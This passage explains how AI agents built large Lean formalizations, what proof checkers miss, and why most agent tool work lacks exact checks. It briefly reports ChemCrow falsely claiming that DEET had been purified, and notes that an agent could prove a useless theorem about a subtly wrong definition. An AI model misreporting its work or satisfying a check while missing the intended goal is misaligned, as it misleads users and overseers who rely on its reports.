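The longest example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced a complete Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues on the project's website, reports that the work exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems.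 Their proof avoids the problem by taking a different route.

### What the proof checker doesn't catch

A project can go off course even when every proof is checked, because Lean's kernel can reject a false proof but can't show the agents which theorem to prove next. In the first Fermat project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others and which still need a proof. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs.

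Lean also can't check whether a statement means what people intended. An agent could write a slightly wrong definition and then prove a true but useless theorem about it. In the first Fermat project, a person wrote the one-line statement of the goal, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Other agents usually checked whether an intermediate statement was true before work on it began, and Anthropic reports that these checks caught several false ones early.

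The checker can itself be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean appear to accept a bogus proof only a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Running a proof through a separately written checker gives some protection, unless both programs have the same bug. Anthropic used two external checkers for its first proof.

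### Why most tool work has no such checker

Lean can check whether a proof is correct because all the information required is in the proof, the statement and the axioms. Most tool calls depend on facts outside the computer or on what the user wanted. A fixed list of station identifiers can stop an agent from querying a station that doesn't exist, but it can't show that the user meant S4 rather than S3. To check that, a program would need an exact version of the user's request, and the user usually writes only a sentence or two in ordinary language.

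Failed attempts also have worse consequences outside mathematics. An agent can submit a hundred bad proofs and lose only computing time. A failed synthesis uses up chemicals, a payment may be hard to reverse, and an agent that deletes the only copy of an experiment can't try again.

Software repair comes closest to formal proof in catching errors early, because an agent can often run the project's tests after each change. But these tests are a weaker check than Lean, which checks every logical step of a proof, because they cover only some cases.

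Developers can still check the parts of a task that have an exact answer. ChemCrow's claim that the DEET had been purified was false, and a program could have rejected it by checking the list of instructions the robot carried out. But somebody would have had to measure the DEET to find out how pure it was.
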